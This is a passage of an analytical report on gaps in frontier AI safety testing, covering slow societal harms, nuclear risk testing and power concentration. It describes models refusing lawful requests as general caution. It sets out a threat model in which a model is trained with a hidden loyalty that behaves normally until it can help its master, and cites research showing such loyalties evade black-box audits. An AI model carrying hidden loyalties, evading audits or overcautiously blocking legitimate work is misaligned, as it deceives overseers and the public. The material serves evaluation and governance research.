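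A report from November 2026 turns the measurement view into a division of labour. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), and contributors included CAICT and several large Chinese developers. The report sorts situations by urgency, which depends on how fast harm spreads and how long people have to intervene, and by potential consequences, which depend on the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm. Each combination has its own priority:

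- Urgent harms with fairly local effects call for a rapid response.
- Widespread harms that accumulate gradually call for long-term monitoring and early adjustment.
- Urgent harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse call for testing before deployment, with thresholds set in advance.
- Less urgent harms that are local and easy to correct call for routine management.

Effects on employment and education mostly belong in the second group. The World Internet Conference recommends tracking them across occupations and parts of the population, and using the findings to adjust job training, career-change support and teaching. These uses are sensible, but they are up to ministries and schools, and nothing in this part of the scheme would lead a developer to change or delay a model.

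The scheme also rules out pre-release testing for some harms that could be tested. Its main evidence of harm in education is the Turkish mathematics trial, in which researchers found both the problem and a design that largely avoided it in a single term. A company could run a similar trial on a new tutoring product before selling it widely.

Gradual disempowerment poses a deeper problem for monitoring because it would be both slow and irreversible. The case for monitoring assumes there will be a long time to intervene, but people could lose the means to correct course before the figures look alarming. The World Internet Conference calls for regular reviews of priorities but sets no numerical thresholds, so it is unclear how bad a trend would have to get to warrant a stronger response.

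Monitoring slow harms would also require new kinds of data. The report draws on a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards reported in the media in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. Such a count works for scams and deepfakes, but it misses harms that don't make the news, such as a pupil never learning algebra or an office quietly ceasing to hire graduates.

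### What companies and governments do now

China has regulated emotional dependence without waiting for anyone to measure it. In April 2026, its internet regulator and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. According to AI Safety in China, the rules apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, but not to products such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants.

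Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They need parental consent for users under 14 and must provide separate modes for different age groups. If a user is at high risk, for example of suicide, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft had required a person to take over the conversation, but regulators dropped this, probably because it would have been hard for large services to do.

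These rules govern how companies design and run a product, so regulators can enforce them without knowing how many people companion chatbots harm. That is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but finding out whether the rules work would take the kind of long study that nobody had when regulators wrote them.

American authorities have taken a similar approach to companions. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Britain's AISI has surveyed the public as well as testing models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that about a third of respondents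 had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. This shows how many people are exposed, but not whether they are harmed.

Developers do some monitoring themselves. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers published a new measure of AI's effects on the labour market, which Chaloupka and Dias da Silva count among the studies consistent with harm to young workers. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the finding, but the study has no threshold attached.

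OpenAI has come closer to a pre-release test. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. The company checks whether a model's replies encourage an unhealthy attachment, which takes days and needs no human participants. Like the employment questions in ForesightSafety Bench, this tests what a model writes, not what happens to its users. The scores could serve as an indirect sign of harm if researchers followed users over time and found that models with worse scores left people lonelier or more dependent. Evaluators already rely on indirect signs for loss of control. OpenAI has both the scores and the users, so it can check for this link better than any outside evaluator.

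## Nuclear and radiological weapons, and the view that others do the testing

Unlike slow societal harms, nuclear weapons risks can probably be assessed long before a model's release. A weapons physicist could judge the model's answers, but may not be allowed to tell the developer which ones were right.

On the delegation view, evaluators publish so little about nuclear risks because governments hold the secrets, and so do the testing themselves and keep the results private. If so, some of the testing that seems to be missing is being done in secret. The best evidence for this view is the US government's work with Anthropic, but the view is much less convincing for other developers and for radiological weapons.

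### Why private evaluators cannot mark the answers

An evaluator testing a model on biology needs questions, correct answers and people who can tell useful advice from a plausible mistake. Many virologists work at universities and publish their methods, so a nonprofit such as SecureBio can find experts to write a test. But nuclear weapons experts mostly work for governments. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), basic design information is public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified.

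When a model confidently answers a question that no public source covers, an evaluator without security clearance cannot tell whether it has worked out a real secret or made something up. An evaluator with clearance can tell, but publishing the graded answers would reveal the secret. Even publishing the questions could show outsiders which problems matter most.

The United States already has an agency for this work, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. The civilian testing bodies have concentrated on other subjects. AISI's main published results on weapons concern chemistry and biology, and the White House's voluntary testing scheme covers hacking, as Stanciuc reported. AISI and the American centre may do nuclear work out of public view, but a government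 with its own weapons laboratories has little reason to train a second group of nuclear testers.

### Material, skill and harm

Experts usually regard fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, as the main barrier to a nuclear weapon. Governments guard it closely, and a chatbot cannot supply it. OpenAI also points to the specialised equipment a builder would need. Pathogens, by contrast, can be grown from a small sample, so skill is a larger part of the barrier to a biological weapon.

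An example with invented numbers shows why this affects how much AI advice adds. Suppose a terrorist group needs both material and skill, its chances of getting each are independent, and AI makes it ten times as likely to have the skill.

| Weapon | Gets the material | Has the skill | Has both | Has both with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Biological | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |

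AI multiplies the risk by ten in both cases, but this adds 0.09 percentage points to the nuclear risk and 4.5 points to the biological risk, fifty times as much. Further advice could not raise the nuclear risk, because the group already has all the skill it needs and still lacks the material.

Chinese regulators give knowledge more weight. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes TC260's warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee said that training data may include the basic knowledge, and that some AI systems can also look up documents while they answer. The NNSA seems somewhat concerned about knowledge too, since it probably wouldn't have spent a year testing Claude if it thought advice was irrelevant.

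The example also assumes that the danger comes from terrorists. A government with a civilian nuclear industry may already have access to material, so missing expertise could be a larger part of what holds it back, although it would also have physicists. OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk is broad enough to include this case because it covers a model that significantly speeds up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, while the people responsible remain undetected. Advice on hiding a weapons programme could count, even if the model had no secret information about weapon design.

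A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It takes less skill to build than a nuclear weapon, and its material is easier to find than fissile material because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. The likely harm is also more limited, and comes more from contamination, fear and expensive cleanup than from mass death.

Whether that harm is severe enough to test for depends on the developer's threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that contaminated a business district could plausibly meet the second threshold but fall far short of the first.

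Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not testing for radiological weapons risks than for nuclear ones. Many people who work with radioactive sources in hospitals and factories have no connection to weapons programmes, so a private evaluator could find qualified experts. The better explanation is that developers consider the harm too small to be a priority.

### The US government's tests of Claude

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed that this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Testing there solves the problem of grading the model's answers, because cleared experts can compare them with what they know.

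After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. The staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

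The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the correct labels, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process. Anthropic reported that, in the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

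The last figure is a weaker guide to ordinary use than it seems. The classifier never flagged a harmless prompt, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (3.8 / 5.2). The share is much lower in real conversations, because very few people who ask about nuclear subjects want to build a bomb.

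The test also had too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms are rare. If it had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. When a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, which is almost 4% for 80 cases. Among 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects, ten of them dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten but might also flag almost 4,000 harmless ones.

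The classifier raised false alarms after Anthropic deployed it. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was using the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic.

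The classifier detects what users ask about, so its accuracy does not measure Claude's own knowledge. The NNSA's red-teaming tested that knowledge, but the findings are secret. Still, the tests led to a new safeguard, which is more than most one-off studies achieve, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the evaluations were continuing. If the NNSA examines each major Claude model, this work would reach step 3 of the coverage scale for one company, but outsiders cannot confirm that it does.

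### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI included nuclear and radiological threats among the risks it tracked in its first framework. To test its o1 model for them, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, whom it had screened for experience in industry and government. They questioned a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, so they could see more of the information it could provide.

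In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lower class, which it calls a Research Category. It fully tracks a capability only if five conditions hold:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the possible harm is severe
- people could not cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021
- the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy

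A nuclear explosion clearly meets the third and fifth conditions. OpenAI's reasons for the change mainly concern the first two. Material is hard to get, which makes the path less plausible, and secrecy makes the capability harder to measure.

The change matters because OpenAI does not commit to testing every major release against a threshold when a risk is in a Research Category. It promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI continued to train its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and to test whether they did. But refusal tests only measure a safeguard, and a model that refuses may still know a great deal about building weapons.

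OpenAI kept most of this position in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and repeated its reasons almost word for word. It lists all four parts of CBRN as a systemic risk, but says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. The second of its three capability tiers covers help with known biological or chemical threats, and the examples in the third are biological. None of the tiers is written for a model with unusual nuclear knowledge.

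OpenAI argues that nuclear weapons development cannot be *fully* studied outside a classified setting. Partial study is still possible, as its own nine experts showed. Google DeepMind took a similar approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Future of Life Institute, specialists asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and it stayed below the company's alert threshold for CBRN. The multiple-choice tests covered only biology and chemistry, so the nuclear work produced expert judgements but no score to compare with the next model's.

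The tests that developers share have the same gap. Google DeepMind and xAI both used questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and cyber offence but has no nuclear section. Its questions measure knowledge related to dangerous work without requiring the most dangerous details. Someone could try the same approach with unclassified nuclear science. The lack of nuclear questions in such a widely used benchmark seems to result more from the inherited habits described earlier than from leaving the testing to others.

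### Chinese official texts and published tests

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards TC260's warning as perhaps Beijing's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models acquire knowledge useful for making weapons. Other Chinese documents from the same autumn are less consistent.

In November 2025, China's government published a white paper on arms control, available in English from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The paper describes the security risks of AI combined with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent. Its nuclear section does not mention AI. That section discusses terrorism but concentrates on keeping sensitive material away from non-state groups, which fits the usual view that obtaining such material is a major barrier to building a weapon.

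AI Safety in China offers a less worrying explanation for the omission. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, and the government may have wanted to draw attention to the workshop. Chinese government bodies have also mentioned AI-related nuclear risks elsewhere. The white paper is therefore weak evidence about the government's priorities.

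CAICT's 58-page safety report from the same month did not discuss CBRN risks at all. This omission is harder to explain, because the institute's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. By contrast, experts working with the World Internet Conference proposed that countries jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas of CBRN and missile technology and share tools for testing.

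Despite this concern, none of the main published Chinese programmes has tested models for nuclear weapons risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran three weapons-related experiments for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. These measured how well models troubleshoot biological procedures, their knowledge of hazardous biology, and their knowledge of hazardous chemistry. Concordia AI's weapons tests also cover only biology and chemistry.

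The view that China's civilian evaluators leave this testing to others rests mainly on an analogy with the United States. China has its own weapons scientists, who could test models much as the NNSA does and would have the same reasons to keep the results secret. They wouldn't need a developer's cooperation, because many leading Chinese models are free to download. But the analogy explains only why such tests could stay hidden, and CAICT's report suggests that civilian evaluators may simply have had other priorities. The institute observed that Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks.

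### Nuclear facilities and nuclear command

AI could also increase nuclear danger without helping anyone build a weapon. For example, attackers could use it to break into the computers of a power plant or weapons facility. Existing cyber tests cover part of the necessary skill. AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system involves the general kind of technology that runs power plants. But an evaluator couldn't find out whether a model could defeat the protections at a particular nuclear site without information that the site's operator has good reason to withhold.

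Another concern is that leaders might rely on AI when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Scale AI and CSIS have started to test how models respond to such situations. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a set of nuclear-policy scenarios for frontier models. Scale AI opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions, and notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared in some form that humans will stay in control of those decisions.

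This is closer to a propensity evaluation than to a test of weapons knowledge, but it shows that companies can test some nuclear subjects in public, since people debate nuclear policy openly. Official AI safety reports, however, usually leave out military uses.

### What secrecy costs

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers shows how secrecy can mislead even careful outsiders. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists Anthropic's published biological tests but nothing on nuclear weapons. It names nuclear and radiological tests only for Google DeepMind. A reader would conclude that Anthropic had done less than Google DeepMind, although Anthropic has the best-known nuclear testing programme of any developer. Nor can a reader tell whether the NNSA tested that particular model.

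Secrecy also hides what happens after a bad result. Cleared testers might find that a model gives dangerous advice, and the developer might then delay the release, add a filter or do nothing. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell these responses apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith alone, but classified testing requires a good deal of that faith.

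Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. A government could publish the names of the models it had tested, the dates, and whether each developer made changes as a result, without disclosing anything about weapons. The NNSA has already adapted classified knowledge for people outside government, when it produced the list behind Anthropic's classifier.

Delegation also depends on nuclear experts and AI developers understanding each other. *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) argues that the two groups urgently need to build shared knowledge. Murphy wrote it after a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with specialists from a new programme on AI and nuclear policy. A weapons expert who doesn't know how to get the best out of a model could easily underestimate what it can do.

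This arrangement works least well for developers of open-weight models. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum to help other developers build similar safeguards with the NNSA. But smaller developers may not have access to cleared testers, and a Chinese company could hardly send an unreleased model to an American weapons laboratory. The laboratory could download the model after its release, but a warning would then come too late, and a classifier like Anthropic's would not protect copies that other people run.

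## Power concentration, and the view that politics keeps it out

Developers can leave testing models for nuclear risks to a government because both want to keep terrorists from getting nuclear weapons. But with power concentration, the government or the developer may be the one misusing the model. According to the political view, evaluators avoid testing for this risk because whoever ran or paid for the tests would be investigating themselves.

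If politics keeps power concentration out of systematic testing, it must do so in two very different political systems. Chinese evaluators work under a ruling party that treats challenges to its power as a security risk. American researchers can publish what they like, but the companies with the best access to the models also sell to the government and depend on its goodwill.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

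Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the best-known threat model in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally, or clings to it, needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to process arrests. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.
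2. As AI systems become able to do this work, a leader needs fewer of these people.
3. The AI systems have to serve the leader and not the law. A head of state could arrange this openly by ordering that military systems obey him personally. Someone with access to a model's training could do it secretly, so that the model behaves normally until it has a chance to help its hidden master.
4. A few people may have exclusive access to the strongest models. They could then plan, hack and persuade with the equivalent of a huge expert staff, while their opponents have nothing comparable.
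5. The group takes control, either in a sudden coup or by removing elections, courts and other checks one at a time.

The leader could be a politician, a general or the head of an AI company. Secret loyalty is especially worrying in the last case, because an army or a ministry might buy the company's model without knowing whom it serves. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can happen without such a leader.

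Some invented numbers show how much the first two steps matter. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. If the plot needs 500 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real conspirators don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others, but a smaller plot is still much easier to keep together.

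Copies of one AI model are even less independent of each other than people are. If one copy refuses to help with a coup, most of the others will probably refuse too, and the coup's leader loses a whole workforce. If it agrees, there may be nobody left to object. A single model's behaviour could therefore matter far more than any one soldier's, which is a good reason to test it.

The second step is probably the least realistic today, because people still do most of the physical work of policing and fighting. Reading intercepted messages and compiling lists of suspects are much easier to automate.

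### Markets and rival states

This danger is separate from market concentration. A company that sells most of the world's chatbots can overcharge its customers, which competition regulators know how to deal with. But a company with few customers could be more dangerous politically if its leaders alone controlled a model far stronger than anyone else's.

Power concentration is also separate from one country's dominance over others, because a model with no national bias could still help a president cancel an election. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the international problem by asking 24 models, half American and half Chinese, to help people from one country gain power or take it from people in another. When the request was to weaken someone without gaining anything, models were slightly more willing to help the Chinese side against the American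 side than the reverse. But refusal rates for the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points, and American and Chinese models leaned the same way.

### The political case in China

China already tests AI models systematically on a question of political power, but the tests protect the state's power rather than limit it. Developers must file a model with the internet regulator before launching it. China Media Project, a research group, describes the safety standards that the regulator released in March 2025, which took effect that November. The standards list 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions in every language the service supports and update it at least once a month.

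One of the main bodies behind the standard also helped write sample questions, some of which check whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed China's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 helped the drafters, so leading developers know these rules well.

On the coverage scale, this testing would count as step 3 or higher, because developers repeat it by a stated method and a failure can block a launch. So Chinese companies can run political tests. But a model would score better on a test for power concentration by refusing some requests a government might make, such as identifying the organisers of a protest. A regulator that lists threats to social stability among its main risks is unlikely to ask for such a test, and an evaluator who proposed one would be taking a personal risk. This is the strongest evidence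 in either country for the view that politics keeps such tests out.

Developers also have little reason to go beyond what regulators require. At China's main AI conference in July, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). According to the same report, frontier developers generally treated safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and already found the existing rules burdensome. The report also describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned.

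#### Foreign monopoly and domestic power

Chinese texts discuss AI and power, but often as a problem between countries. One of the 17 inherent risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* is that certain countries use technological monopoly and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. None of the 17 concerns a leader who uses AI against their own people.

An item on closed models comes closer. TC260 warns that their developers alone design the safety rules, that the rules are not transparent, and that outsiders struggle to audit them. These conditions could help someone hide a loyalty in a model, but the committee presents them as a technical weakness. TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the internet regulator, which also enforces the content rules.

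Tse and colleagues, at Concordia AI and Z.AI, treat the "diffusion of power" as a benefit of open weights, because it spreads AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies. This weakens one step in the coup threat model, since nobody has exclusive access to a model that anyone can download. But open weights make another danger worse, because an official who runs a downloaded model can remove its refusals. Few actors have more resources than a state, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and adapting them takes so much computing power.

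The World Internet Conference report leaves out military AI entirely, and so omits the armed forces, which most coups depend on. Its five risk areas are crime and misuse, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society, and catastrophic risks. The last mainly covers loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Chinese politics alone does not explain the military exclusion, since the report had Western contributors, one of whom helped lead the programme, and AI safety reports from other countries usually leave out military uses too.

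Politics is a weaker explanation for the lack of Chinese tests aimed at companies. The party has a strong reason to find out whether a company's founder has built a private loyalty into a model that ministries will use. The regulator has already called for routine testing for backdoors in open-source components, a closely related technical problem. An evaluator could probably propose an audit for hidden loyalties to private owners or foreign governments with little political risk, yet none of the main published programmes includes one.

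### The political case in the West

Western evaluators face conflicts of interest more than censorship. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* describes a standoff between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order.

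Each side in that dispute could accuse the other of concentrating power. Amodei's red lines would limit what officials could do to citizens, while Hegseth objected that a private company was overruling an elected government. A developer that tested for power concentration would have to decide which requests from officials were legitimate, and publish its answer while trying to win government contracts. The American testing centre could not easily decide this either, since its own officials have been informally instructed to report to the White House.

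A second dispute, in November 2026, was about giving power to AI itself. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei, in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, but Axios stood by its report.

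Nobody in that argument had to say *which* humans should be in charge, although an AI system that obeyed one dictator perfectly would still be under human control. The argument also shows that a company might hesitate to publish a bad result on this subject because rivals would quickly use the result against it.

Developers seem more comfortable treating the model, rather than the people who control it, as the source of the risk. One of Anthropic's system cards includes the risk of "undermining decisions within major governments", but lists it under alignment risk, which covers what a misaligned model might do. In the coup threat model, the AI may be doing exactly what whoever controls it wants.

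### Evidence against the political view

Western institutions have openly discussed power concentration. The EU Code gives it as an example of a risk for developers to consider, and Martorell and colleagues note that a United Nations advisory body lists it too. They also point to developers' guidelines for their models. Anthropic's guidelines from January 2026 state that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's state that its models should not erode civic participation. Companies would be unlikely to write this down if they wanted to avoid the subject.

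Anthropic has also started testing for it. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that the company now uses his collection of authoritarian requests to train and evaluate its models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports the results under "Undermining liberal democracy", and they show further improvement. This is good evidence against a general taboo, especially because some of Hall's scenarios involve abuses by AI companies, such as using customers' data to find and target a company's critics.

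The improvement is harder to interpret because Hall posted his scenarios online, and a model trained on them may have learned the answers. He therefore wants future scenarios to stay secret, and wants OpenAI and Google to adopt the test as well.

Tests may also be scarce because they are hard to write. Instructions for making a dangerous virus more contagious are harmful almost regardless of who asks for them. But when an official asks for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", as in one of Hall's examples, the request could be for an ordinary public service or for a system for punishing dissidents, and the model usually has too little context to distinguish them.

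Hall also gives the case against teaching models to refuse such requests. Democracies already have elections and courts to control officials, and a private company that programs its model to overrule them is taking power for itself. This objection is fairly strong for borderline requests, where a cautious model would obstruct a lot of legitimate government work. It is much weaker for requests to jail the opposition or cancel an election, since few people would want a human civil servant to help with those either.

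Difficulty and politics partly overlap as explanations for the lack of systematic testing. A test is hard to write partly because people disagree about which uses of power are legitimate, and they disagree most when their own side is in office.

### Refusal tests

The simplest test is to ask a model for help with an abuse of power and record whether it refuses. In March 2026, Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Euphemistic wording made the models only a little more compliant. But when Hall asked for routine technical work on projects whose authoritarian purpose was plain, all five models complied almost every time. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their grades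 against human ones.

DeepSeek's poor result does not show that Chinese models in general are more willing to help. Grok is American, and when Martorell and colleagues compared twelve models from each country, they found no clear difference. The Chinese models refused somewhat more often, but this could have been chance.

Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests about shifting power in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments. They sorted the requests by who gains and who loses, and added 192 control requests that don't shift power but that models tend to refuse for other reasons.

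| Type of request | Average refusal rate across 24 models |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The three main types had the same order of refusal rates in all 24 models. The refusal rate for taking power is six percentage points higher than the first two rates added together, so something about the combination seems to make models refuse more often. Martorell and colleagues hypothesize that models tend to refuse requests that would entrench power.

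The models' odds of refusing to help a user take power also roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could hinder a leader whose agents have to ask other models for help, but only if the agents disclose that they are AI.

A high refusal rate on this test is not necessarily good, because none of the requests involves harmful or illegal means. For example, a model should probably help an employee who wants a promotion that would displace the boss, even though the employee is asking to take power. Models that refused many of these requests also tended to refuse many of the control requests, which suggests that the scores partly measure general caution. The test also covers only the first reply, with the models' reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching reasoning on lowered refusals on average.

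An evaluator could separate good judgement from general caution by writing the requests in pairs. In one version, a governor asks for a plan to put all police under a single command during a flood, with the legislature's approval and an end date. In the other, the governor also wants to ignore the courts and postpone an election. If the model refuses a share *u* of the unlawful requests and a share *w* of the lawful ones, then *u* − *w* measures how well it tells them apart.

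Suppose one model refuses 90% of the unlawful requests and 60% of the lawful ones, while another refuses 75% and 5%. The first looks safer if only unlawful requests are counted, but it scores 30 points on the paired test, against 70 for the second. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Hall's test mostly measures *u*, and PowerBench comes closer to measuring *w*, but neither pairs each unlawful request with a matching lawful one.

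Emergencies would make especially useful pairs, because governments can lawfully restrict some rights in an emergency but can also use one as a pretext. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) could be a starting point. It tests models from the United States and China on 1,152 scenarios in which someone limits a right. The scenarios vary in who limits the right, which group is affected, how severe the limit is and whether there is a state of emergency.

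An evaluator would also need to test in several languages. Martorell and colleagues found that each model refused noticeably more in some languages than in others, and that these languages mostly differed from model to model. An English-only test could therefore miss the language in which a model refuses least.

If these separate studies are counted, Western coverage of power concentration rises from step 1 to step 2 of the coverage scale. Anthropic would reach step 3 if it kept testing every major model and let the results affect its decisions. China stays at step 1 at most. Foreign researchers have tested Chinese models, but none of the main Chinese evaluators has published a comparable test.

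### Hidden loyalties and privileged insiders

A refusal test uses the version of a model that ordinary customers get, so a model secretly loyal to someone could pass it easily. Auditors would have to look for the loyalty directly, and early results are discouraging. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a hidden loyalty in test models. Standard black-box audits never detected it when the auditors didn't know whom the model served, and detected it at most 17% of the time when they did. Checks of the training data did better.

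Real auditors could at least start with a short list of suspects, such as the company's leaders and the head of government. But they would probably also need the training data, which the developer controls. Anthropic has concluded that deliberately engineered misalignment is a low risk. That conclusion is useful evidence about a rogue employee but much less convincing about the chief executive, because a chief executive can usually replace the people who reached it.

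Insiders may not need a hidden loyalty if they can use a model without its safeguards. Developers make such versions for legitimate reasons, as OpenAI did for its nuclear tests. Free Systems says that the head of a frontier developer or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and that restraining them requires rules outside the model.

An evaluator could still check how hard it would be, using something more like a bank audit than a model test. The auditor would list every version of the model that lacks safeguards, including unreleased ones, and who can use or grant access to each. With the board's permission, a senior manager could then ask for unrestricted access without giving a proper reason, to see whether anyone refuses. The auditor would also check whether the company logs all use of these versions, and whether the people in the logs can edit them.

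Developers already have some of the necessary tools. OpenAI, for example, monitors how its staff use models. But such monitoring is designed mainly to catch misbehaving models and employees, and the people who run it ultimately answer to the company's leaders. An auditor looking for abuse by company or government leaders would have to report to someone whom neither the chief executive nor the head of government can dismiss. That rules out both a company's safety team and the American testing centre.

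## Which explanation fits the evidence

Each of the four explanations fits well with the risk its supporters would pick as an example. Inherited threat models explain the lack of routine tests on groups of agents, and measurement explains the lack of tests on employment. Delegation explains American testing for nuclear risks, and politics explains why Chinese evaluators don't test whether a model would help officials identify protesters. A harder check is whether each explanation also fits the other three risks, and loss of control, which evaluators in both countries do test.

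Loss of control is useful here because we can learn more from an existing test than from a missing one. Evaluators will test for a risk regularly only if they have thought of it, have a method and the resources to test for it, face no political pressure to avoid it, and don't believe someone else is already testing for it. Suppose each of these conditions holds 80% of the time, independently. All five would then hold for only about a third of risks (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). If a test is missing, at least one condition has failed, but we can't tell which from the gap alone. If evaluators do run a test, any obstacles they faced didn't stop them.

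### What each explanation predicts

If ease of measurement decided coverage, evaluators in both countries would test whatever is easy to measure and leave out the rest. If they kept to inherited threat models, both countries would have much the same gaps, and evaluators would add subjects only after a new product or incident forced them to. If they delegated these risks to other bodies, that work should leave traces, such as a published method or a changed safeguard, even if the results are secret. If politics decided coverage, each country's gaps would be in subjects that are sensitive for its own government or companies, and official documents would avoid the same subjects.

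The table applies these predictions to the four neglected risks. Each cell gives the prediction, followed by how well it matches the public evidence as of early December 2026.

| Explanation | Multi-agent failures | Slow societal harms | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited threat models | Few tests until agents spread, then more: fits | Gaps in both countries: fits | Regular Western tests, since CBRN was on the first lists: does not fit | Gaps in both countries: fits, though Western tests have begun |
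| Measurement | Regular tests of small teams, none of open markets: half fits | Regular trials of tutoring tools, no tests for job losses: half fits | Regular tests of unclassified knowledge, none of secrets: does not fit | Regular refusal tests, none for hidden loyalties: half fits |
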